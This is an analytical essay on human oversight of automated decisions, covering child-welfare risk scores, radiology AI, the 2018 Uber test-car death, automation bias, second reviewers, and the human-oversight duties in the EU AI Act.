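Hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records about everyone in the case. The score reflects the chance that a child will enter foster care or be the subject of another report. If the foster-care part reaches 18, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

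Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a software fault had distorted some of the scores. Database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of real entries, so a family with a history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still correct or close, but some were wrong enough to change whether the screener needed a supervisor's approval.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could draw on what the caller had said and had access to the records behind the score. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, points out that those records still showed the correct history when the software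 had misread it.

Screeners could have agreed with correct scores more often than with faulty ones without noticing the fault. Even someone who never looked at the score would show this pattern, because decisions based on a family's real circumstances will match correct scores more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, so the screeners did not ignore it completely. They may have consulted it mainly when a call left them unsure, which was its intended use.

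Low trust in the tool could be only part of the explanation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which screeners considered the tool unreliable and had very little information about how it worked, but general distrust would have made them disregard correct scores as well as faulty ones. To treat the two differently, they needed another source of information that agreed with the correct scores.

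Later work suggests that the screeners also changed who came under investigation. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier study with updated county data and again found that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the screeners did. A smaller disparity does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, since the analysis does not show which children were in danger.

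A randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county provides better evidence on that question (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to review new reports. The trial covered 4,681 cases, and in a randomly chosen subset the teams could look up a score for the child's risk of entering foster care. They consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions in that subset.

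The teams investigated no more families with the tool than without it, but hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score. Investigations shifted towards children at greater risk of harm, but not simply towards those with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done by itself, but they could not test this directly because the algorithm never decided a case alone.

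The score used only records that the social workers could already see. Notes from their meetings suggest that it saved them some searching through a family's history and let them focus more on the current report, including whether anything at home had changed. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases. The trial tested a working tool rather than a faulty one, but it shows that a score can help people who don't follow it mechanically.

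### Patient histories and X-rays

Radiologists also judged cases better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, such as the patient's history, but seeing the AI's predictions made no difference on average. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023) by varying whether professional radiologists saw the predictions and whether they saw the contextual information.

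The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also wrongly treated those predictions as independent of their own judgments, when both were partly based on the same image. If a harmless shadow looks like pneumonia, it may mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A patient's history doesn't come from the image, so errors in reading the image don't affect it.

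Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI. Two of them have since reported a related problem in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). In an online fact-checking experiment, people gave AI predictions too little weight but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Even someone who trusts the AI too little could therefore miss its confident mistakes by not checking hard enough.

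The social workers who combined a score with their own judgement did better than we would expect from this advice. They heard about a family's current situation, which was not in the algorithm's data, and they discussed each case as a group. The radiologists, by contrast, relied mainly on evidence that the AI also had.

### When does extra information help?

These studies suggest the hypothesis that extra information helps people catch a system's errors when the information is independent of the system's output and relevant to the errors the system is likely to make. A patient's eye colour is independent of an AI's reading of an X-ray but irrelevant to whether the patient has pneumonia. An explanation from the AI is relevant but not independent. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports an experiment with 257 medical students in which explanations raised accuracy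 by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the AI was wrong.

| People giving the judgement | What they could check the advice against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline screeners | The call and the family's records | Followed faulty scores less often |
| Doctors with a traffic light | Ratings from three other models | Scored 7.6 points higher |
| Radiologists | The patient's history | Better judgements |
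| Students in a flight simulator | Gauges that were always right | Followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Teachers | A list of right and wrong answers | Left about half of the error or more |
| Doctors listening to heart sounds | Their own first answer | No clear benefit |

The first three rows fit the hypothesis, although the radiology result concerns accuracy in general rather than the AI's mistakes. The students and teachers are a problem for it, because they went wrong despite having independent information that settled the question. Independent, relevant information is therefore not enough to prevent mistakes.

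The students probably didn't look at the gauges, and Skitka's scenarios suggest that they would have done better if the two readings had been side by side. But the placement of information can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers had the list in front of them. Perhaps they treated the suggested grade as a reasonable opinion about how strictly to mark, and settled on a compromise. The screeners had to form a picture of the family to do their job, so they didn't have to remember to check their independent information.

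The heart-sound experiment fits better than it first appears, because participants who formed a view before seeing the AI's advice gained no new information. They only recorded an uncertain judgement earlier. An outside check, such as the correct diagnosis for every tenth recording, might have helped them decide whether to doubt the AI or themselves.

In the child-protection trial, the score helped social workers by saving them time, even though they could have looked up everything in it. So added information does not have to be new to be useful, as long as the people using it have relevant knowledge that the system lacks.

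All of this relies heavily on comparing different professions and tasks. Only the radiology experiment and the traffic-light trial randomly assigned who received extra information, and neither varied how independent that information was.

In one part of their study, Huang and colleagues showed Danish doctors both a dipstick result and an AI result. Sometimes the AI had already used the dipstick in its prediction, so the dipstick added no new information, and the researchers told the doctors so. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection, a positive AI result should raise the estimate to 67%, and a positive dipstick that the AI has already used should leave it there. A doctor who counts the dipstick again will arrive at 80%. The doctors responded to the duplicated evidence almost exactly as they did to independent evidence, and prescribed more antibiotics as a result.

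Telling people that two sources overlap is evidently not enough to stop them counting the same evidence twice. Huang and colleagues propose that AI tools either give doctors only information they don't already have, or combine everything into one result and hide the parts. Hiding the dipstick result would prevent double counting, but it would also remove one of the few ways a doctor could notice that the AI was wrong.

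## Who answers for the decision: the Uber test-car death and second reviewers

Participants in most of these experiments had little to lose by following bad advice. In ordinary work, somebody may have to answer for the result. Organisations often try to improve oversight by adding a second reviewer or making one person answerable. Both remedies are relevant to the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person a court punished, although investigators also faulted Uber and the state of Arizona.

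### What the car detected

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own experimental driving system, and Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 350 feet ahead, pushing a bicycle across the road, and the car was travelling at 44 mph.

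| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
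| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. Although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the system treated her as standing still after most label changes. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

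The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring very hard or very sudden braking, and had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second then, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. Vasquez got no alert during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. The system then planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber allowed emergency braking to prevent a crash but not merely to soften one. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

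An alert at the start of the delay would almost certainly have come too late as well. At 44 mph, the car covered 70 feet in just over a second, and it needed about that distance to stop even with the hardest braking the road allowed. Vasquez would have had about a tenth of a second to react. Earlier in the trip, she took control three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging, although nothing was urgent then.

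The Volvo's own safety equipment would have acted sooner. Its collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. Automatic braking alone prevented the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, re-enacted the crash with a dummy and also found that a standard XC90 avoided the collision or slowed down a great deal.

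A warning at 2.5 seconds would have left Vasquez about 1.4 seconds to look up and brake fully, which is little time for someone looking at a phone. The loss of the automatic brakes probably mattered more, because they did not depend on her reacting.

### The operator and the empty seat

A camera in the cabin showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console from six seconds to about one second before impact. She had put her phone there before the drive, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet Uber provided for recording events, but its log showed that she hadn't touched it.

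The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had causal power, one of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, because the wheel and brakes worked. She would also have had enough information, another of their conditions, if she had watched the road, but she was not paying attention.

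Bainbridge noted that attention is hard to sustain when very little happens. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. This repetition explains a wandering mind better than it explains watching a television show, which Uber's rules forbade.

Uber used to put two people in each test car, one behind the wheel and one in the passenger seat recording unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it moved the recording to a tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez, who had begun her training in the passenger seat, started working alone that October. Operators now had an extra task that required looking away from the road, and they no longer had a companion who might spot a hazard or remind them of their job.

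Supervisors could check on operators by watching the cabin video, but they rarely did, and usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

### Several causes and one conviction

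The Board does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. It determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber, which it traced to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It cited two further factors, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

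Prosecutors originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Uber faced no criminal charge, and the county attorney who reviewed the case announced in March 2019 that she found no basis to hold it criminally liable. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

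The contrast doesn't by itself show that the courts treated Vasquez unfairly. She broke a clear rule, and prosecutors could point to what she did in the seconds before a death. It is much harder to prosecute a company for decisions that several departments made months apart, none of which would have killed anyone on its own.

### Many hands, bystanders and crumple zones

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government policy, he wrote, that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were people treating bugs as inevitable, people blaming the computer, and companies owning software but disclaiming liability for it.

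Uber's decisions fit Thompson's description. The car could wait a second before braking because an operator was there to take over. Uber solved a radar problem by switching off Volvo's equipment. One operator seemed enough because the tablet had made the recording easier. Each decision was defensible as long as the other safeguards held, but nobody had the job of considering the decisions together. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

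Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people who still have time to act do less because they think others may act. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with what they believed were other participants but were actually recordings. One of the recorded speakers then seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% when they believed one other person was listening and 31% when they believed four were. Diffusion differs from the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of tracing a result back to someone and can arise even when everyone works hard.

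In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines who gets blamed after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame even if they had little control over what went wrong. EPIC, an association of ethnographers, points out in a summary that this protects the technology instead of the person. One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

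Vasquez fits this description only in part. A reviewer who receives three hundred proposals a day fits it better, because no one could check them all, however careful they were. Vasquez had more control than anyone over the last six seconds, and she could have seen Herzberg by watching the road. But she had no say over the braking delay, the disabled Volvo equipment or the empty passenger seat, and these made a few seconds of inattention far more dangerous.

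One person can thus take the blame for an accident even when several people shared responsibility beforehand. Several people at Uber made decisions that relied on the operator to catch any problems those decisions let through. When nobody caught one, the operator was the obvious person to blame. Outside observers may add to this blame, since research on warning systems suggests that they tend to overestimate how much a user contributes to the result when the system is far more capable than the user.

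### Adding a second reviewer

In theory, adding a second reviewer greatly reduces missed errors. If two people each miss 20% of errors and work independently, both should miss the same error only 4% of the time. The same reasoning supports double checks on drug doses and bank transfers, and a European rule requiring two people to confirm certain biometric identifications.

Skitka compared pairs with students working alone, using the simulated flights from her other experiments. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. One member of each pair steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the display and worked through multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than students flying alone.

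If both members of a pair had watched independently and as carefully as a lone student, pairs should have missed only about 0.6 of the unannounced events and followed about 1.8 of the wrong instructions. An experiment of this size should have detected such a large improvement. *Automation bias and errors* (2000) likewise reports that crews and solo performers were equally likely to miss events that the aid did not announce.

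The multiplication problems may have kept the second student too busy to help much, though second reviewers at work usually have other duties too. The students also had not trained to check each other, as professional pilots do. But Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied professional aircrews in 2001 and found that the errors persisted. This comparison is less direct than the one with the students because, as Skitka notes, the pilots' simulation included only two-person crews.

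One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. In an older experiment that Skitka describes, people had to detect brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin, among them Domeinski and Dietlind Cymek, have looked for the same effect in people who monitor automation. In an early experiment, people who shared the task with a crewmate checked the automation less than people who worked alone, and the pair's combined checks did not differ significantly from one person's. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, participants who believed a second person was monitoring in parallel also checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller among participants who expected someone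 to track their individual performance and report it back to them.

Loafing has to be fairly severe to cancel the whole benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one person working alone misses a share p of the errors, and each member of a pair misses a larger share q. If they work independently, the share of errors they both miss is q², so the pair is no better than one person when q reaches the square root of p. For example, reviewers who each miss 9% of errors alone would each have to miss 30% in a pair.

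The students who heard the seizure were almost exactly at this point. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 15% failed to help in time. The square root of 0.15 is about 0.39, and 38% failed when they thought one other person was listening. The chance that at least one of two such students would act is therefore about 86%, compared with 85% for a student alone. With five listeners it would be about 84%. The experiment had only 52 students, so the close match is partly luck.

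Two reviewers may also miss the same errors even if both make a full effort. When both read the same misleading summary, or both assume that no alert means no problem, their mistakes are not independent, and the chance that both miss an error is much higher than q². Giving the second reviewer a different source of evidence would probably help more than asking both to check the same screen more carefully.

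The other member of the pair can also be a machine. According to The Psychologist, Cymek and colleagues asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others saw boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected. Late in the session, the robot missed five defects. Students paired with it found an average of 3.3 of these, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time inspecting the boards, so the students with the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention. Linda Onnasch, one of Cymek's co-authors, told Robohub that motivation would probably fall further on long, routine shifts. But Cymek considered the laboratory setting the study's main limitation and wanted to test skilled workers in their usual jobs.

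These experiments make it doubtful that a second person in the Uber car would have doubled the chance of spotting Herzberg. But a colleague in the next seat would have noticed Vasquez watching her phone, and she might never have taken it out. None of the experiments tested whether having company prevents such a flagrant lapse. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and divided the work more clearly. The driver's only duties were to watch the road and take over in an emergency, while the passenger recorded events and served as a second monitor. This clearer division should reduce loafing, much as sending a hospital alert to a team whose job is to respond makes clear who should go.

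### Making one person answerable

People can also shift responsibility to a machine. In Skitka's comparison of students with and without an automated aid, some who had the aid agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. Those who agreed followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66, and missed more of the events it failed to announce. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* calls this kind of distance between people and the consequences of their actions a moral buffer. But the students answered after the session, so those who knew they had done badly may have been making excuses.

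Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested in 2000 whether making people answerable would counteract automation bias. They told students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those who had to answer for their response speed or steering did not. People seem to put their effort into what they expect to have to justify. Cigna held its doctors to the wrong measure with a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared claims.

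*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit. In the experiment, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

Professional pilots responded less than students to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to pilots' performance in simulated flights. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots also answer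 to their employers and regulators for their flying every day, so an experimenter's request may add little for them, whereas students start with almost nothing at stake.

Other pressures at work can also outweigh accountability. Spatola argues that scarce time, productivity targets and managers' approval turn careful review into routine acceptance, especially after the system has often helped. For example, a reviewer who must explain every late file but only the occasional wrong one has good reason to approve files quickly.

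### Control or only liability?

Information gives an operator more control only if it comes early enough, and in a usable enough form, to change the decision. Otherwise it may only increase the operator's liability. In an extreme example, the alert in the Uber car gave Vasquez a fifth of a second, too little time for anyone to stop the car, yet the log correctly records that the system alerted its operator before the crash. Similarly, if a Cigna doctor had had the full patient file on the screen, the doctor would still have had no time to read it, but could no longer have said that the company had withheld it.

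A record of who approved what can deter carelessness even if it gives the operator no new information. The Berlin participants checked more when they expected individual feedback, and Skitka's students made fewer errors when they had to account for their accuracy. Neither group needed better information to improve. This is a good argument for recording approvals where the operator has the time and authority to make a real decision. Recording approvals helps much less when a reviewer has three hundred proposals, because the threat of blame doesn't give the reviewer more time.

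Which decisions an organisation holds against reviewers also affects their judgement. If it investigates only harmful approvals, a cautious reviewer will refuse too much. Asking for explanations only of rejections encourages reviewers to approve too much, as Sterz and colleagues warned. Checking a random sample of both approvals and refusals for accuracy would avoid that bias, and would come closest to the kind of accountability that worked in Skitka's experiment.

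Operators also need to expect that someone will look at the record. Uber had a phone rule, a penalty for breaking it and a camera pointed at the driver's seat. But supervisors watched the video so rarely that it could have done little to deter Vasquez, though it later helped the people who investigated her.

Uber has since installed cameras that detect when an operator has looked away from the road for several seconds. The cameras alert the operator at once and send a report to a supervisor, who reviews the recording. This should catch someone watching television, but it may miss someone who stares at the road without taking it in, as the students working with the robot seem to have done with their circuit boards.

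## What European law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Most of its specific duties concern what overseers know and whether they can intervene. None sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum workload, so a company could meet many of the requirements by improving its displays and still leave its reviewers badly rushed.

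The Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The second covers AI built into products, such as medical devices, that fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

### What Article 14 asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the oversight rules as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

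A provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. *Understand and monitor.* They know the system's abilities and limits well enough to spot malfunctions and unexpected results.
2. *Remain aware of automation bias.* They keep in mind that people tend to rely too much on a system's output.
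3. *Interpret.* They can read the output correctly with the tools available.
4. *Override.* They can decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard or reverse its output.
5. *Stop.* They can bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the first three mainly support epistemic access, and the last two mainly support causal power. They give much less support to sustained attention and the wish to reduce risk.

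Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields could easily lead to somebody's detention.

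Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer. Even if neither knows the other's answer, the same blurred image may mislead them both.

### Who has to do what

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

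| Duty | Who has it | What it gives the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and monitoring, 14(4)(a) | Provider | Information |
| Awareness of automation bias, 14(4)(b) | Provider | Information |
| Interpretation, 14(4)(c) | Provider | Information and tools |
| Override and stop, 14(4)(d) and (e) | Provider | A means of intervening |
| Competence and training, 26(2) | Deployer | Skill |
| Authority, 26(2) | Deployer | Authority |
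| Necessary support, 26(2) | Deployer | Possibly time and a manageable workload |

If a provider's instructions said that one reviewer should handle no more than, say, 50 cases a day, the deployer would have to follow that limit, although Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. However, a provider that wants to sell to busy customers has little reason to set such a limit.

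### The automation-bias clause

Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). It names only automation bias, and they found no explanation in the drafting history for why it names no others.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that only the provider has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload and working conditions, which also contribute to the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26's references to competence, training and support should be read as extending the duty to deployers. That reading is plausible, but the text does not state it.

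Providers might also treat the clause as a duty to print a warning. Skitka's experiments suggest that a warning would achieve little, since adding "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Laux and Ruschemeier think a warning would not satisfy the law either, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, which they take to mean that a provider's measures have to work.

The emphasis on over-reliance could also lead providers to encourage reviewers to reject too much output. A provider worried about fines might design a system that constantly warns that its output may be wrong, and some people would then lose out when reviewers overturned correct decisions. Under-reliance does happen, as with the Danish doctors who gave too little weight to AI test results.

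A breach would be hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it. Re-enacting the oversight as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the company told its overseers and the time stamps on their decisions. An average of 1.2 seconds per case, as at Cigna, would be damaging evidence.

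### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities.

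Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The provider can keep selling new units of the same model. If a system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The exemption spares companies from redoing old products, but it may discourage a provider from redesigning a poor oversight screen if that would count as a significant change.

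The same amendment relaxed a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 is stricter and requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the competence the job needs.

### A loan reviewer with two minutes per case

Suppose a bank buys a new system in 2028 that recommends approving or refusing loans. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses, so the duties apply. The reviewer's screen shows the applicant's file, the recommendation, the main reasons for it, the system's known weaknesses and a warning about automation bias. The override button works, and the bank has trained its reviewers. But each reviewer gets only two minutes per case, or 240 cases in eight hours, and a proper check takes ten minutes.

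| Clause | Has anyone breached it? |
|---|---|
| 14(4), the five abilities | Probably not, since every display and control works |
| 14(1), design for effective oversight | Perhaps the provider, if it should have expected this pace |
| 26(1), following the instructions | The bank, if the instructions call for a longer review |
| 26(2), competence and training | Nobody, on these facts |
| 26(2), authority | The bank, if managers punish reviewers for overriding |
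| 26(2), necessary support | Arguably the bank, if support includes enough time |

The final row is probably the best argument against the bank, because training is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to apply it. The bank would reply that the law lets it organise its own staff. Article 26 also treats a bank as meeting its duty to monitor the system if it follows the governance rules in financial services law, but this does not apply to its duty to support reviewers.

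The bank may find it harder to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already applies. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. If reviewers followed nearly every recommendation because they had no time to do anything else, the bank would need one of Article 22's exceptions, such as the applicant's consent.

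### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has challenged the belief that adding a person makes automated decisions safe. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) rejects twelve common assumptions. It offers practical advice but does not interpret the law.

| Subject | Assumptions that the EDPS rejects |
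|---|---|
| The system | It will operate only in the conditions its designers expected. It will hand unusual cases to a person. |
| People and the system together | Automation does not influence human judgement. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. The person has the authority to decide. People and machines work better together. The person has a suitable way to override the system. Transparency and explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings. |
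| The person | Operators know what to do. They are able to do it. They have fitting intentions. |

Several of these assumptions failed at once in Poland's employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

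The EDPS says only that the assumption about transparency "can sometimes be misleading", which is a weaker claim than its list suggests. Explanations tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases, but may not expose its limits in unusual ones. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices became less accurate. The EDPS still recommends explainable systems. Its position fits the earlier experiments fairly well, since explanations in those experiments helped mainly when they made checking easier.

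More time would not solve every problem at the bank either. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first.

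### Does an oversight duty legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm because people cannot reliably do the checking expected of them, so the presence of a reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. Officials and vendors can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. The EDPS, which cites Green, warns that relying solely on human operators as the final safeguard may legitimise defective systems. It recommends public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses a system, and a ban on systems that violate fundamental rights.

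The AI Act avoids part of this problem because it requires human oversight in addition to other safeguards, including accuracy and risk management. A provider can't lawfully sell an inaccurate high-risk system even if someone will check its output.

But Laux and Ruschemeier point to an exception that supports Green's worry. Providers can decide for themselves that some Annex III systems are not high-risk, for instance if a system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The exception sets no standard for what the reviewer must do, so a superficial review could help exempt a system from Article 14. The provider must document its reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation, but nobody has to approve the classification first.

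An oversight duty can still strengthen a reviewer's position. If a manager bans overrides, as some did in Poland, the reviewer of a high-risk system will be able to reply that Article 26 requires the employer to give overseers the necessary authority. Someone who challenges a decision can ask whether the reviewer had the required training and support, and the logs may show how long the review took. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a breach of Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine.

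This defence works only if employees dare to object or authorities investigate. Green is largely right if a training certificate and a working button are enough to prove effective oversight, but his objection is much weaker if a company has to show that its reviewers catch errors.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. The bank would do well on a checklist covering displays, controls and training. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests assessing whether operators can supervise a system and intervene when necessary. This is closer to testing whether oversight works, but the paper does not set a pass mark.

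The bank could mix 50 fictional applications, each with a wrong recommendation, into 5,000 real ones. If reviewers caught 20, the catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. That range is wide, but it would rule out a catch rate of 80%. The bank would also have to count how many correct recommendations the reviewers rejected.

The bank could then give some randomly chosen reviewers ten minutes per case. If they caught 35 of another 50 planted errors, the improvement of 30 percentage points would be strong evidence that the two-minute limit had caused reviewers to miss errors. A regulator could use that result to argue that the bank had not given its reviewers the necessary support.

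Anthropic's planted-command study shows that such tests are practical with more than a thousand people. Airport-style X-ray screening uses a similar method, Threat Image Projection. Software inserts fictional threats into the images and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends this technique to keep overseers attentive, and its results could also be evidence of how well they perform.

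Planted errors can test reviewers only if everyone agrees on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software whose provider considers a result unfair if women's selection rate is below 80% of men's. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the result fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not rely on such a fixed threshold. A bank could safely plant a misread salary, but that would reveal little about whether reviewers notice subtle discrimination.

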